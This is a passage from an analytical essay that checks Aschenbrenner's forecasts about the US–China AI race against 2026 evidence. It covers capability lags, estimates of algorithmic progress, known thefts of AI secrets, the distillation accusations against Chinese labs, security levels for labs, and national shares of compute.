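At Aschenbrenner's rate of one order of magnitude a year:

lead in effective compute = 10^(months of lag ÷ 12)

An eight-month lead amounts to a factor of about 4.6, which covers everything that makes American models better, including larger training runs. Aschenbrenner's default lead was a factor of 10 to 100 from algorithms alone, so the whole measured lead is less than half the smallest algorithmic lead he described.

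Aschenbrenner may have underestimated how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of capability, much as CAISI does. To estimate how much capability rises with compute alone, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share methods but differ in size. They attributed the industry's remaining progress to better algorithms. By their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, about twice as fast as Aschenbrenner assumed. Among the models with the best algorithms at each date, it falls ninefold a year.

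These numbers are very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave such different results that the sixfold estimate has a range from 1 to 50.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. On Aschenbrenner's trend for physical compute, GPT-4's successors would have used at least 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs by then. Measured from the lowest estimate for GPT-4, Kaplan's 10²⁶ limit implies that training compute for such models grew at most 2.3-fold a year. This is only a rough check, because it compares models from two companies.

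| Source of growth rates | Algorithms, per year | Physical compute, per year | Value of 4.4 months | Value of 8 months | Value of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 3.2× | 3.2× | 2.3× | 4.6× | 5.6× |
| Ho and colleagues, with Kaplan's limit | 6× | 2.3× | 2.6× | 5.8× | 7.2× |
| Ho and colleagues, with Aschenbrenner's compute | 6× | 3.2× | 2.9× | 7.1× | 9.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9× | 3.2× | 3.4× | 9.3× | 12× |

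Each month of lag matters more when progress is faster. On the most generous of these assumptions, an eight-month lag comes close to the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range, and a nine-month lag reaches it.

### How much of the lead is algorithms

The part of the American lead due to algorithms is the lead in effective compute divided by the lead in physical compute. DeepSeek V4-Pro's main training took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. American companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, but Kaplan's limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs is a plausible upper end for them.

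| Size of the American training run | Compared with V4-Pro | Algorithmic lead if 8 months = 4.6× | Algorithmic lead if 8 months = 7.1× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 1× | 4.6× | 7.1× |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs | 3.2× | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs | 10.6× | 0.4× | 0.7× |

A number below one means that DeepSeek had the better algorithms. So it is unclear who is ahead, but America doesn't have a tenfold advantage in any of these cases. The unreleased models could change that. If the true lag is eleven months and the faster growth rate is right, America's total lead is about 15-fold, and all of it would be due to algorithms if the training runs were the same size. This is the combination of assumptions under which Aschenbrenner's lower figure holds.

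American companies are unlikely to have a tenfold algorithmic lead given the short lag that testers found, because they also have far more compute. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. With a tenfold algorithmic lead, the total advantage would be a factor of 360, or about two and a half years at Aschenbrenner's rate. Much of OpenAI's hardware serves customers, so its advantage in training is smaller, but the lag that testers found is only about a quarter of those two and a half years.

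Comparing only the main training runs also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight models that were equally good at predicting text after the main stage of training. The newer ones still did better on Epoch AI's combined index, and their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. That half came from later training, such as reinforcement learning, and from longer thinking. Kaplan makes the related point that a model's success at predicting text doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A Chinese company could therefore match its American rivals in the main stage and trail them only because of what comes afterwards, which is roughly how DeepSeek's founder explained the lag to investors.

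The evidence suggests that Chinese developers are within a small factor of American ones in algorithms, and possibly level with them, though some of that closeness may come from distilling American models. Aschenbrenner expected the default American lead to open up over a few years, but by late 2026 it had not done so in the models that anyone could test.

### Whether the gap is changing

Sources differ on whether the gap is narrowing, holding steady or widening. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to 4 to 8 months. In hacking, UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2. McGuire thinks China is holding its position. The Decoder reads CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and CFR's article on V4 raises the same possibility.

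Part of the confusion comes from when the tests are done. The lag grows by a month every month until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. CAISI published its result for V4 a week after the preview came out, when V4's lag was near its shortest. A test just before the release would have shown China further behind.

The strongest sign of a widening gap came on 8 December 2026, when the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Huxiu. The gap had been four points in January, but Artificial Analysis had since changed the test, giving 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex agent tasks. The best open model trailed by three points on 1 September and by 12 under the new version, so much of that increase probably reflects harder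 questions.

The gap then grew from 12 points to 18 on the same version of the test. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. The widening is real, though at seven points a month American models would have gained the whole 18 points in about three months. Low prices also made up for less of the Chinese models' disadvantage than before. In May, CAISI had found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 later scored 42 at a cost of $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

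Chinese models probably trailed American ones by four to nine months in 2026, depending on the task, but whether the lag is growing or shrinking is unknown. One burst of American releases can't establish a trend, and the long-running data series that show China catching up come mostly from votes and short questions. A year of results from the same unpublished tests, run on each new model as it comes out, would be enough to distinguish a lasting change from the effect of release timing.

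## Evidence on stolen weights, leaked methods and copied outputs

Chinese models may be only months behind because Chinese researchers are good, because their employers copy American work, or both. A company can copy a rival's model by taking its weights, learning the unpublished methods used to train it, or distilling it, which means training its own model on that model's answers. Aschenbrenner's security chapter covers weights and methods but not distillation, which American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of in 2026.

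| What the copier takes | What it gains | What it still needs | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A finished model that it can run and modify at once | Chips to run the model | A transfer of several terabytes from the owner's servers |
| Methods | Cheaper or better training for every later model | Chips, data and engineers for its own training run | Often none, because a conversation can be enough |
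| Answers | Training data, mainly for the later stages of training | A base model of its own and the chips to train it | Millions of requests in the owner's records |

### Known thefts from American companies

Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) called weights the asset that AI companies most need to protect. She puts a leading model's file size at several terabytes, which makes theft difficult but possible. Copying four terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about nine hours.

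In April 2026, Toner told the senators about three thefts of AI secrets, none of which involved weights. The hearing was about China's theft of American innovation, so a known Chinese theft of a frontier model would have been her strongest example. But she gave examples rather than a full count, so her list does not rule out secret, undetected or later thefts.

The case with a clear link to China involved Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who took large amounts of confidential material while working at Google in 2022 and 2023. According to the indictment, quoted in Situational Awareness, he pasted text from Google's source files into a notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. The Justice Department charged him in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"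 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

Aschenbrenner called the Ding case probably "the tip of the iceberg". The case shows that an employee could get secrets out of one of the best-protected American companies with ordinary office software, but it is weaker evidence that China gained much. Much of the material concerned Google's AI chips, and Toner points out that chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, most of which belong to TSMC.

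In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and stole information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared. It presented the breach as a reason to fear that China could do the same, but did not attribute the breach to China.

Toner's most recent example is Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from it, and Toner thinks much of this could help train advanced models. Chinese developers are short of such data, but Toner does not say who the hackers were.

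Some secrets get out without being stolen. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, mentions that the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in spring 2026, and assumes that Chinese developers studied it. The code included a routine meant to spoil models that others train on the tool's output, so the leak also exposed one of Anthropic's defences.

### Does the recipe fit in a one-hour call?

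Some critics of Aschenbrenner argue that stolen methods would not help China much, because training a large model takes tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up through practice and rarely write down. He responds in a footnote to the China chapter of Situational Awareness by dividing the necessary knowledge into two layers. The first is the engineering skill to keep a huge, delicate training run going, which he thinks Chinese laboratories already have. The second is the recipe, such as the model's design and the right balance between its size and the amount of training data. He thinks someone could explain the recipe in "a one-hour call". Improvements to the recipe are usually separate changes, so a team that can already train large models should be able to add them one at a time.

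In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, drew on the judgements of 20 experts in AI and security to examine how such methods leak. They found that some methods take only a few sentences to explain. The attention mechanism central to modern language models is so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Other methods, such as a complete training pipeline, can take tens of thousands of lines of code. They saw no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to protect.

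Aschenbrenner was therefore right that many individual ideas could be explained in a call, but went too far in claiming that the whole recipe could be. A thief might learn in an hour that a method works and roughly how, but would need either the code or a good deal of new engineering to reproduce a large pipeline.

The RAND researchers also stress that a stolen method is of little use without enough chips, data and skilled engineers. The evidence supports Aschenbrenner on engineers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan have all trained models with more than a trillion parameters, so lack of experience would not stop them from using a stolen method. They have less experience with Chinese chips. DeepSeek reportedly gave up an attempt to train on Huawei's Ascends in 2025, and a method from an American laboratory would not have included fixes for Huawei's software.

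Data is harder to pass on in a conversation than methods. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that half of its core researchers were labelling data in 2026. If so, the company knew what data it needed but still had to spend months producing it. Both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge gave little attention to this problem.

Tacit knowledge may also become easier to steal. Lohn compares AI with the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are hard to build from stolen designs and harder to keep running, because both take experience that is in engineers' heads. But companies are now writing down more of how they work so that AI agents can use it. A hacker could then copy knowledge that China once had to hire people to get.

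Hiring is still an important way for methods to leak. Toner says that researchers often carry algorithmic secrets to a new employer, sometimes in another country. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance had emailed almost everyone named on the paper about Google's Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. That account is hearsay. Such recruiting would be legal, and it is hard to prove which ideas a new employee brings.

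The value of a stolen method also depends on how soon the thief would have found it anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, getting the field's new methods four months early is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute, and getting them two years early is equivalent to having eight times as much. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, so he saw theft as decisive. If Chinese researchers are only months from finding the same methods, China gains much less by stealing them.

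### The distillation accusations of 2026

Distillation is a standard technique. Google, for example, uses it to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and Toner says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider it a breach of their terms of service to use their models to train competing ones.

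Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

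Anthropic's largest accusation concerns Alibaba. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude and almost 25,000 accounts to people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Those exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a much higher count for May to July. It accused seven Chinese developers in all and published totals for five.

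| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two developers are SenseTime and MiniMax. The totals cover different periods, so they can't be meaningfully added together. Alibaba's figure overlaps with the one in the June letter.

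Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Even so, the number of exchanges is large for training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the later training of R1, and Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times that. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than it observed in these campaigns, but it does not give the size of the gains.

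On 8 September the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA on the distillation of American AI models. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and said the campaigns had begun by late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports their claim that Moonshot distilled 18 American models for Kimi K2 and K3. Three weeks after the advisory, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

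The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. This is a weaker charge than saying that the government ordered them. Aschenbrenner had predicted an intelligence operation by the Chinese state, whereas the agencies describe companies copying their competitors in campaigns that the state probably knew about.

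### How China answered

None of the six companies in the advisory replied to requests for comment, The Next Web reports. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the claims to suppress Chinese companies. Its spokesperson argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

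When Anthropic's letter about Alibaba became public in June, Alibaba did not respond to the state-run Global Times. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

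The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge that companies used fake accounts to distil models they were not allowed to use. Lohn says it is unclear whether this counts as computer fraud, copyright circumvention or economic espionage under American law. The Senate was considering a bill on the matter in April 2026.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures because only Anthropic can see its records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) provides better independent evidence. It draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which show Chinese organisations using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. Together with the similar accusations from three American companies, this leaves little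 doubt that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale.

### How much distillation explains

Toner and the American agencies disagree about how much distillation matters. Toner testified that it clearly helps but is unlikely to be "the sole—or even primary—factor" in China's ability to follow so closely. She warned against making policy on the assumption that Chinese progress rests only on theft. Five months later, the agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

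The agencies had newer information than Toner, who spoke before the campaigns of May to July, and they may also have secret evidence. But the number of requests shows how hard companies tried to distil American models, not how much their own models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

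Toner's view fits better with how developers build models. A model's answers do not reveal most of its design, so DeepSeek could not have learned from Claude's answers how to compress a model's memory, nor could Moonshot have learned from them how to build its new kind of attention. Distillation also does not replace the main stage of training, so Moonshot needed the chips for Kimi K3's main run however many answers it collected.

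Distillation can help much more with later training, where developers teach a model to reason, write software and use tools. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted these abilities. Chinese companies were also short of good data for them, and American models' answers are a cheap substitute for human experts' work. The agencies said DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training leaves out the cost of data from distillation. If they are right, R1 depended more on American models than DeepSeek has admitted, although DeepSeek could still have developed its reinforcement learning independently.

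In 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Neither Anthropic's September list nor the agencies' advisory includes ByteDance. Yet in March 2026 its best model was within 3% of the leading American model in votes on chatbot answers. If the ban was real and staff obeyed it, a Chinese company could get close on that measure without distillation. But ByteDance is one of China's richest AI companies, and a smaller one might have needed distillation more.

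Better defences against distillation may soon provide a stronger test. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, EconoTimes reports. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved. If he was right, the accused companies should fall further behind in 2027, especially in programming and other long tasks, while ByteDance should be less affected. The American lead grew in autumn 2026, but a burst of American releases could explain that just as well.

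### How well laboratories protect their secrets

RAND published five security levels for model weights in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended them to methods. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
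| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists for several years, up to $1 billion |

The resources for level 3 describe outside groups. An employee acting alone has far less money but starts with access to the secrets.

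Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, without grading individual companies, that most frontier developers may already have many of the protections in levels 1 and 2 and could probably begin on level 3 now. That would be better security than Aschenbrenner described in 2024, but far less than stopping Chinese intelligence would take. Lohn describes many AI companies as newcomers with little experience of serious espionage, whose business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology.

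It is therefore unwise to assume that any leading laboratory could keep its methods from a determined Chinese operation in 2026. Protection at level 4 would include shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel and a requirement that two people be present when anyone opens the most sensitive material. Level 5 would add isolated networks, staff with security clearances and possibly living quarters on site. Some of these measures take years to put in place and may require the government's help, as Aschenbrenner also argued. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether they were worth the cost. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was necessary, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought it essential.

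Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are in more places. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers need to discuss methods, write them into code and remember them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge among separate groups so that no employee has all of it. Aschenbrenner's estimate that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of a given breakthrough is consistent with this recommendation.

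Aschenbrenner argued that America should accept some delay in exchange for secrecy, because keeping 90% of its speed is better than losing everything to theft. A 10% slowdown would set America back about five weeks a year, so secrecy would leave it further ahead than it would otherwise be only if China were set back by more than that. This would easily happen if China depended on stolen methods, but might not if Chinese researchers found most methods on their own.

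Companies can also protect a model by not selling it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. But Lohn argues that this gives China a new reason to steal such a model, because theft is the only way to find out what it can do. Mythos is also good at finding security flaws, so both the model and Anthropic's list of unfixed flaws would be useful to an intelligence agency. He thinks China had only limited motives to steal AI until recently, so scant evidence of theft up to 2025 is a poor guide to the years ahead.

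### The forecast of a leak by June 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China between June 2025 and June 2026. The thefts from Google and OpenAI happened before he wrote, so they cannot confirm his forecast. The Mercor breach and the Claude Code leak happened within that period, but Mercor lost training data and Anthropic lost product code. Neither company is known to have lost methods for training a frontier model.

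It is hard to say which methods will be key. The best candidate so far is reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to guard. DeepSeek published its version in January 2025, five months before his predicted window opened. China therefore had an important method sooner than he expected, probably without stealing it.

The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none took place. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone thinks there is a probability *p* that China stole important methods, and that a theft would by now have become public with probability *d*. If nothing has become public, the probability of a theft falls to:

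p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

With *p* at 50% and *d* at 80%, the result is 17%, so silence would be quite reassuring. If only a quarter of thefts come to light, the result is 43%. If only one in twenty does, which is possible for ideas passed on in conversation, it is 49%, and the silence is almost no evidence against theft.

Several facts suggest that *d* is low. The public learned of OpenAI's breach the year after it happened, and Ding began taking files in 2022 but was not charged until 2024. With similar delays, a theft in the spring of 2026 might not become public until 2027 or 2028. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about break-ins, and in April 2026 Lohn was still recommending that the government require AI developers to report them. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, went much further and assumed, without giving evidence, that China was already downloading everything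 from American laboratories every night.

The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence on whether weights were stolen. If Alibaba had a copy of Claude on its own servers, it could have generated the same answers there without Anthropic noticing, and would have had little reason to send Claude up to three million requests a day through thousands of accounts. The same is true of DeepSeek and Moonshot, so these companies probably did not have the weights of the Claude models they were copying. A Chinese intelligence agency might still have the weights and be keeping them to itself, for example to use in hacking.

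This kind of evidence is less helpful for methods. Chinese developers may match American ones in algorithms, but they could have done so either by stealing methods or by finding them independently. Some secrets probably leaked, if only through hiring and conversation, but no public evidence shows that China needed such leaks to stay close. Aschenbrenner's more cautious warning about poor security still stands, although his outright forecast remains unconfirmed.

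### Methods that China publishes

Chinese companies also openly share much of what they learn, and American laboratories are free to use the methods in these companies' technical reports. The American laboratories now publish little about their own models, so outsiders cannot tell how much they have adopted. American accusations of theft therefore cover only part of the exchange.

American businesses also benefit from Chinese open-weight models. Lohn says that Chinese companies have overtaken American ones in this area, and that even major American companies use the Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He thinks the free models also hurt the United States by taking customers from the companies that paid for the original research. If developers trained those models partly on Claude's answers, Anthropic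 is now competing with free products built partly on its own work.

Aschenbrenner joked in a footnote that American laboratories shared their advances with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. For reasoning models, American university researchers could learn the details from a Chinese company that published them. If Chinese companies stop publishing, as the leading American ones have, it will be much harder to tell which side is learning from the other.

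## Which other countries and companies were left out, and why

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness names China as the only rival that could match the United States. Other countries appear as allies, suppliers, places to build data centers, or thieves of AI secrets, but none builds AGI independently. The essay treats competition among American companies mainly as a problem that the US government will solve by bringing them into one project.

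### Allies, building sites and thieves

Britain comes closest to being an equal partner. Aschenbrenner places the leading laboratories in the US and the UK, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. He suggests a pact like the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. Churchill and Roosevelt agreed there to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else unless both consented. Aschenbrenner would also include Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry.

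He would also rather see new chip factories in Japan and South Korea than in America, where such projects have been slow and expensive. In Situational Awareness he compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and running an AGI data centre abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there. He therefore opposes putting these data centres in the Gulf, even though funding is easy to get there. He writes that America came to regret its dependence on Middle Eastern energy in the 1970s, and that a Gulf ruler could gain power over AGI just by hinting that he might seize the data centre.

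Situational Awareness treats Russia, Iran and North Korea as hacking threats. It warns that poor security would let them, as well as China, steal superintelligence, and predicts that America will have to stop them from using it to develop weapons. It proposes offering most other countries, including non-democracies, a deal modelled on the nuclear treaties. America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

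He explains in a footnote that he expected only "2-3 or so leading players" because clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. He thought open-weight models would continue to spread the benefits but would trail the frontier by a couple of years. At the end of 2025 they trailed by four to eight months, so a country that cannot make a near-frontier model can download one and build on it. The United Arab Emirates did this in 2025 with K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

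### Three tests for a near-peer

In Aschenbrenner's account, a near-peer must be able to match the leader during the intelligence explosion, which he expects to take less than a year. A country more than a year behind would start its own explosion after the leader had finished, so a year is a sensible limit on how far a near-peer's models can lag behind the leader's.

A one-year lag also implies a minimum amount of compute. On his figures, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a country with a tenth of America's chips and equally good methods would be a year behind. A rival that needs American permission to buy chips can compete only as long as the US government allows it. A near-peer should therefore have a model developed at home that is less than a year behind, more than a tenth of America's compute, and the ability to keep training without foreign suppliers.

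| Country | Best-known models | Less than a year behind? | Over a tenth of US compute? | Could continue without foreign suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen | Yes, 4 to 9 months | Yes, about 14% | Partly, with far fewer chips |
| UK | Gemini, partly developed in London | Only if Google's model counts as British | No | No |
| France | Mistral | Probably not | No | No |
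| UAE | Falcon, K2 Think | Not shown | No | No, it needs US licences |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | Not shown | No | No, it needs US licences |
| South Korea | EXAONE, HyperCLOVA X | Not shown | No | No, though it leads in HBM |
| Japan | PLaMo, tsuzumi | Not shown | No | No, though it makes key tools |
| India | Sarvam | Not shown | No | No |
| Israel | Jamba | Not shown | No | No |
| Canada | Command | Not shown | No | No |
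| Russia | GigaChat, YandexGPT | Not shown | No | No, and US sanctions already block its chip imports |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, so China added about 14% as much as the United States. All other countries together added the remaining 18%, and a single country would need two-fifths of that to pass the test.

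The best evidence that no other country comes close is in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses a dataset of about 500 large systems compiled from company announcements, rankings and web searches. In March 2025 the European Union had about 6% as much AI computing power as the United States. The dataset's totals imply that all countries outside the US, China and the EU combined had roughly as much as the EU. France, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were all investing in their own AI infrastructure, but most of their projects were small compared with the leading American systems. Pilz and colleagues add that the US government could withhold the chips if such a project threatened American dominance.

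Evidence on the models themselves is more limited, because the US government's testers at CAISI drew trend lines only for American and Chinese ones. Training compute offers an indirect check. Poleg adds up the estimated compute used to train the notable models in an Epoch AI database, dividing each multinational model equally among its countries, and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. The database includes only selected models, so it could miss a strong one whose maker published little.

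The best-known independent developer outside the United States and China is Mistral, in France. Mistral said it trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The model uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for each token, which makes it almost the same size as DeepSeek-V3, released a year earlier. This suggests that Mistral was following Chinese developers, who were themselves months behind the Americans, although similar size does not prove similar ability.

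China is the only country in the table that passes on both models and compute. It only partly passes on supply, because it can make processors but still depends on foreign memory and machines for large volumes. A stricter limit of six months behind would disqualify China, because a near-peer would then need about a third of America's compute, and China has far less. Under that limit, its models would pass on some tasks and fail on others. Aschenbrenner was right that no other country was closer than China, but whether China is close enough depends on how fast he expects the last stage to go.

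### How few chips a frontier model needs

A shortage of chips does not fully explain why the other countries are so far behind. Most Claude models of 2026 stayed under Kaplan's limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs. About 9,300 H100s could do that much computation in a year at the speed DeepSeek reported for V3. If the final run uses a fifth of a programme's total compute, the whole programme would need about 47,000 H100s for a year.

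One frontier programme would need roughly 0.2% of the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about five million H100 equivalents, around a quarter of the total, so the world had about 20 million at the end of 2025.

Among the countries left out, only Saudi Arabia has had permission to buy almost enough chips to train a frontier model. In May 2025 it secured the right to import 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Phenomenal World's *The Arab monarchies turn to Silicon Valley* (2026). At 2.5 H100 equivalents each, that is about 45,000 H100s. But a frontier developer also needs people who have trained such models before, expensive data for the later stages of training, and enough customers to pay for the next model. American and Chinese companies have been building up all of these for years. A country that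 bought the chips today would still have to recruit the team, and it would need many more chips to serve users or automate research with the trained model.

### Why counts of compute by country disagree

Epoch AI's figures of 72% for the United States and 10% for China differ from the 75% and 15% that Pilz and colleagues found in March 2025, but the two counts cover different things. Epoch AI tracks chips mainly through customs records, which works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Pilz and colleagues counted individual supercomputers running on one date, and their list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

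The choice of unit also affects China's share. The 75% and 15% refer to arithmetic in 16-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues also converted the systems into H100 equivalents, using the lowest-precision format each chip supports, down to eight bits. Chips without a fast eight-bit mode count for less in that conversion. On this measure the United States had 850,000 and China 110,000, so China had 13% of the American total instead of about 20%. If the American share was 72 to 75%, China's was between 9 and 10%. The change of unit could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the two counts, so the drop from 15% to 10% is poor evidence that China lost a third of its share in a year and a half.

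Both counts can miss hidden chips. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in the supercomputer data as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. In customs records, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China, so whether an analyst counts some servers in Malaysia or in China depends on which country's records they use. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

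Knowing where every AI chip is would not show who can use it. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies legally owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents raises that share to between 8 and 9%. Adding the roughly one million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad raises it to nearly 14%.

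| What the count covers | China's share |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 18% |
| Computing power in China, added since 2022 | About 10% |
| Supercomputers in China, 16-bit, March 2025 | 15% |
| Chips that Chinese companies own legally, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| The same, with smuggled chips | 8 to 9% |
| The same, with smuggled chips and chips rented abroad | Nearly 14% |

The top two rows together imply that the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to the export controls.

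The last row is the most useful for Aschenbrenner's question because a developer can train a model on rented chips. The US government can also change that row most easily, and the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is an attempt to do so. Ownership by Chinese companies does not amount to state control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* states that its China category does not mean the government owns the chips.

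Throughout the industry, the country where an activity takes place can differ from the country whose companies own it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which countries hold a position in each. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Four activities take place in Vietnam, while a Vietnamese company holds one position. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give a government control.

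### American chips in the Gulf

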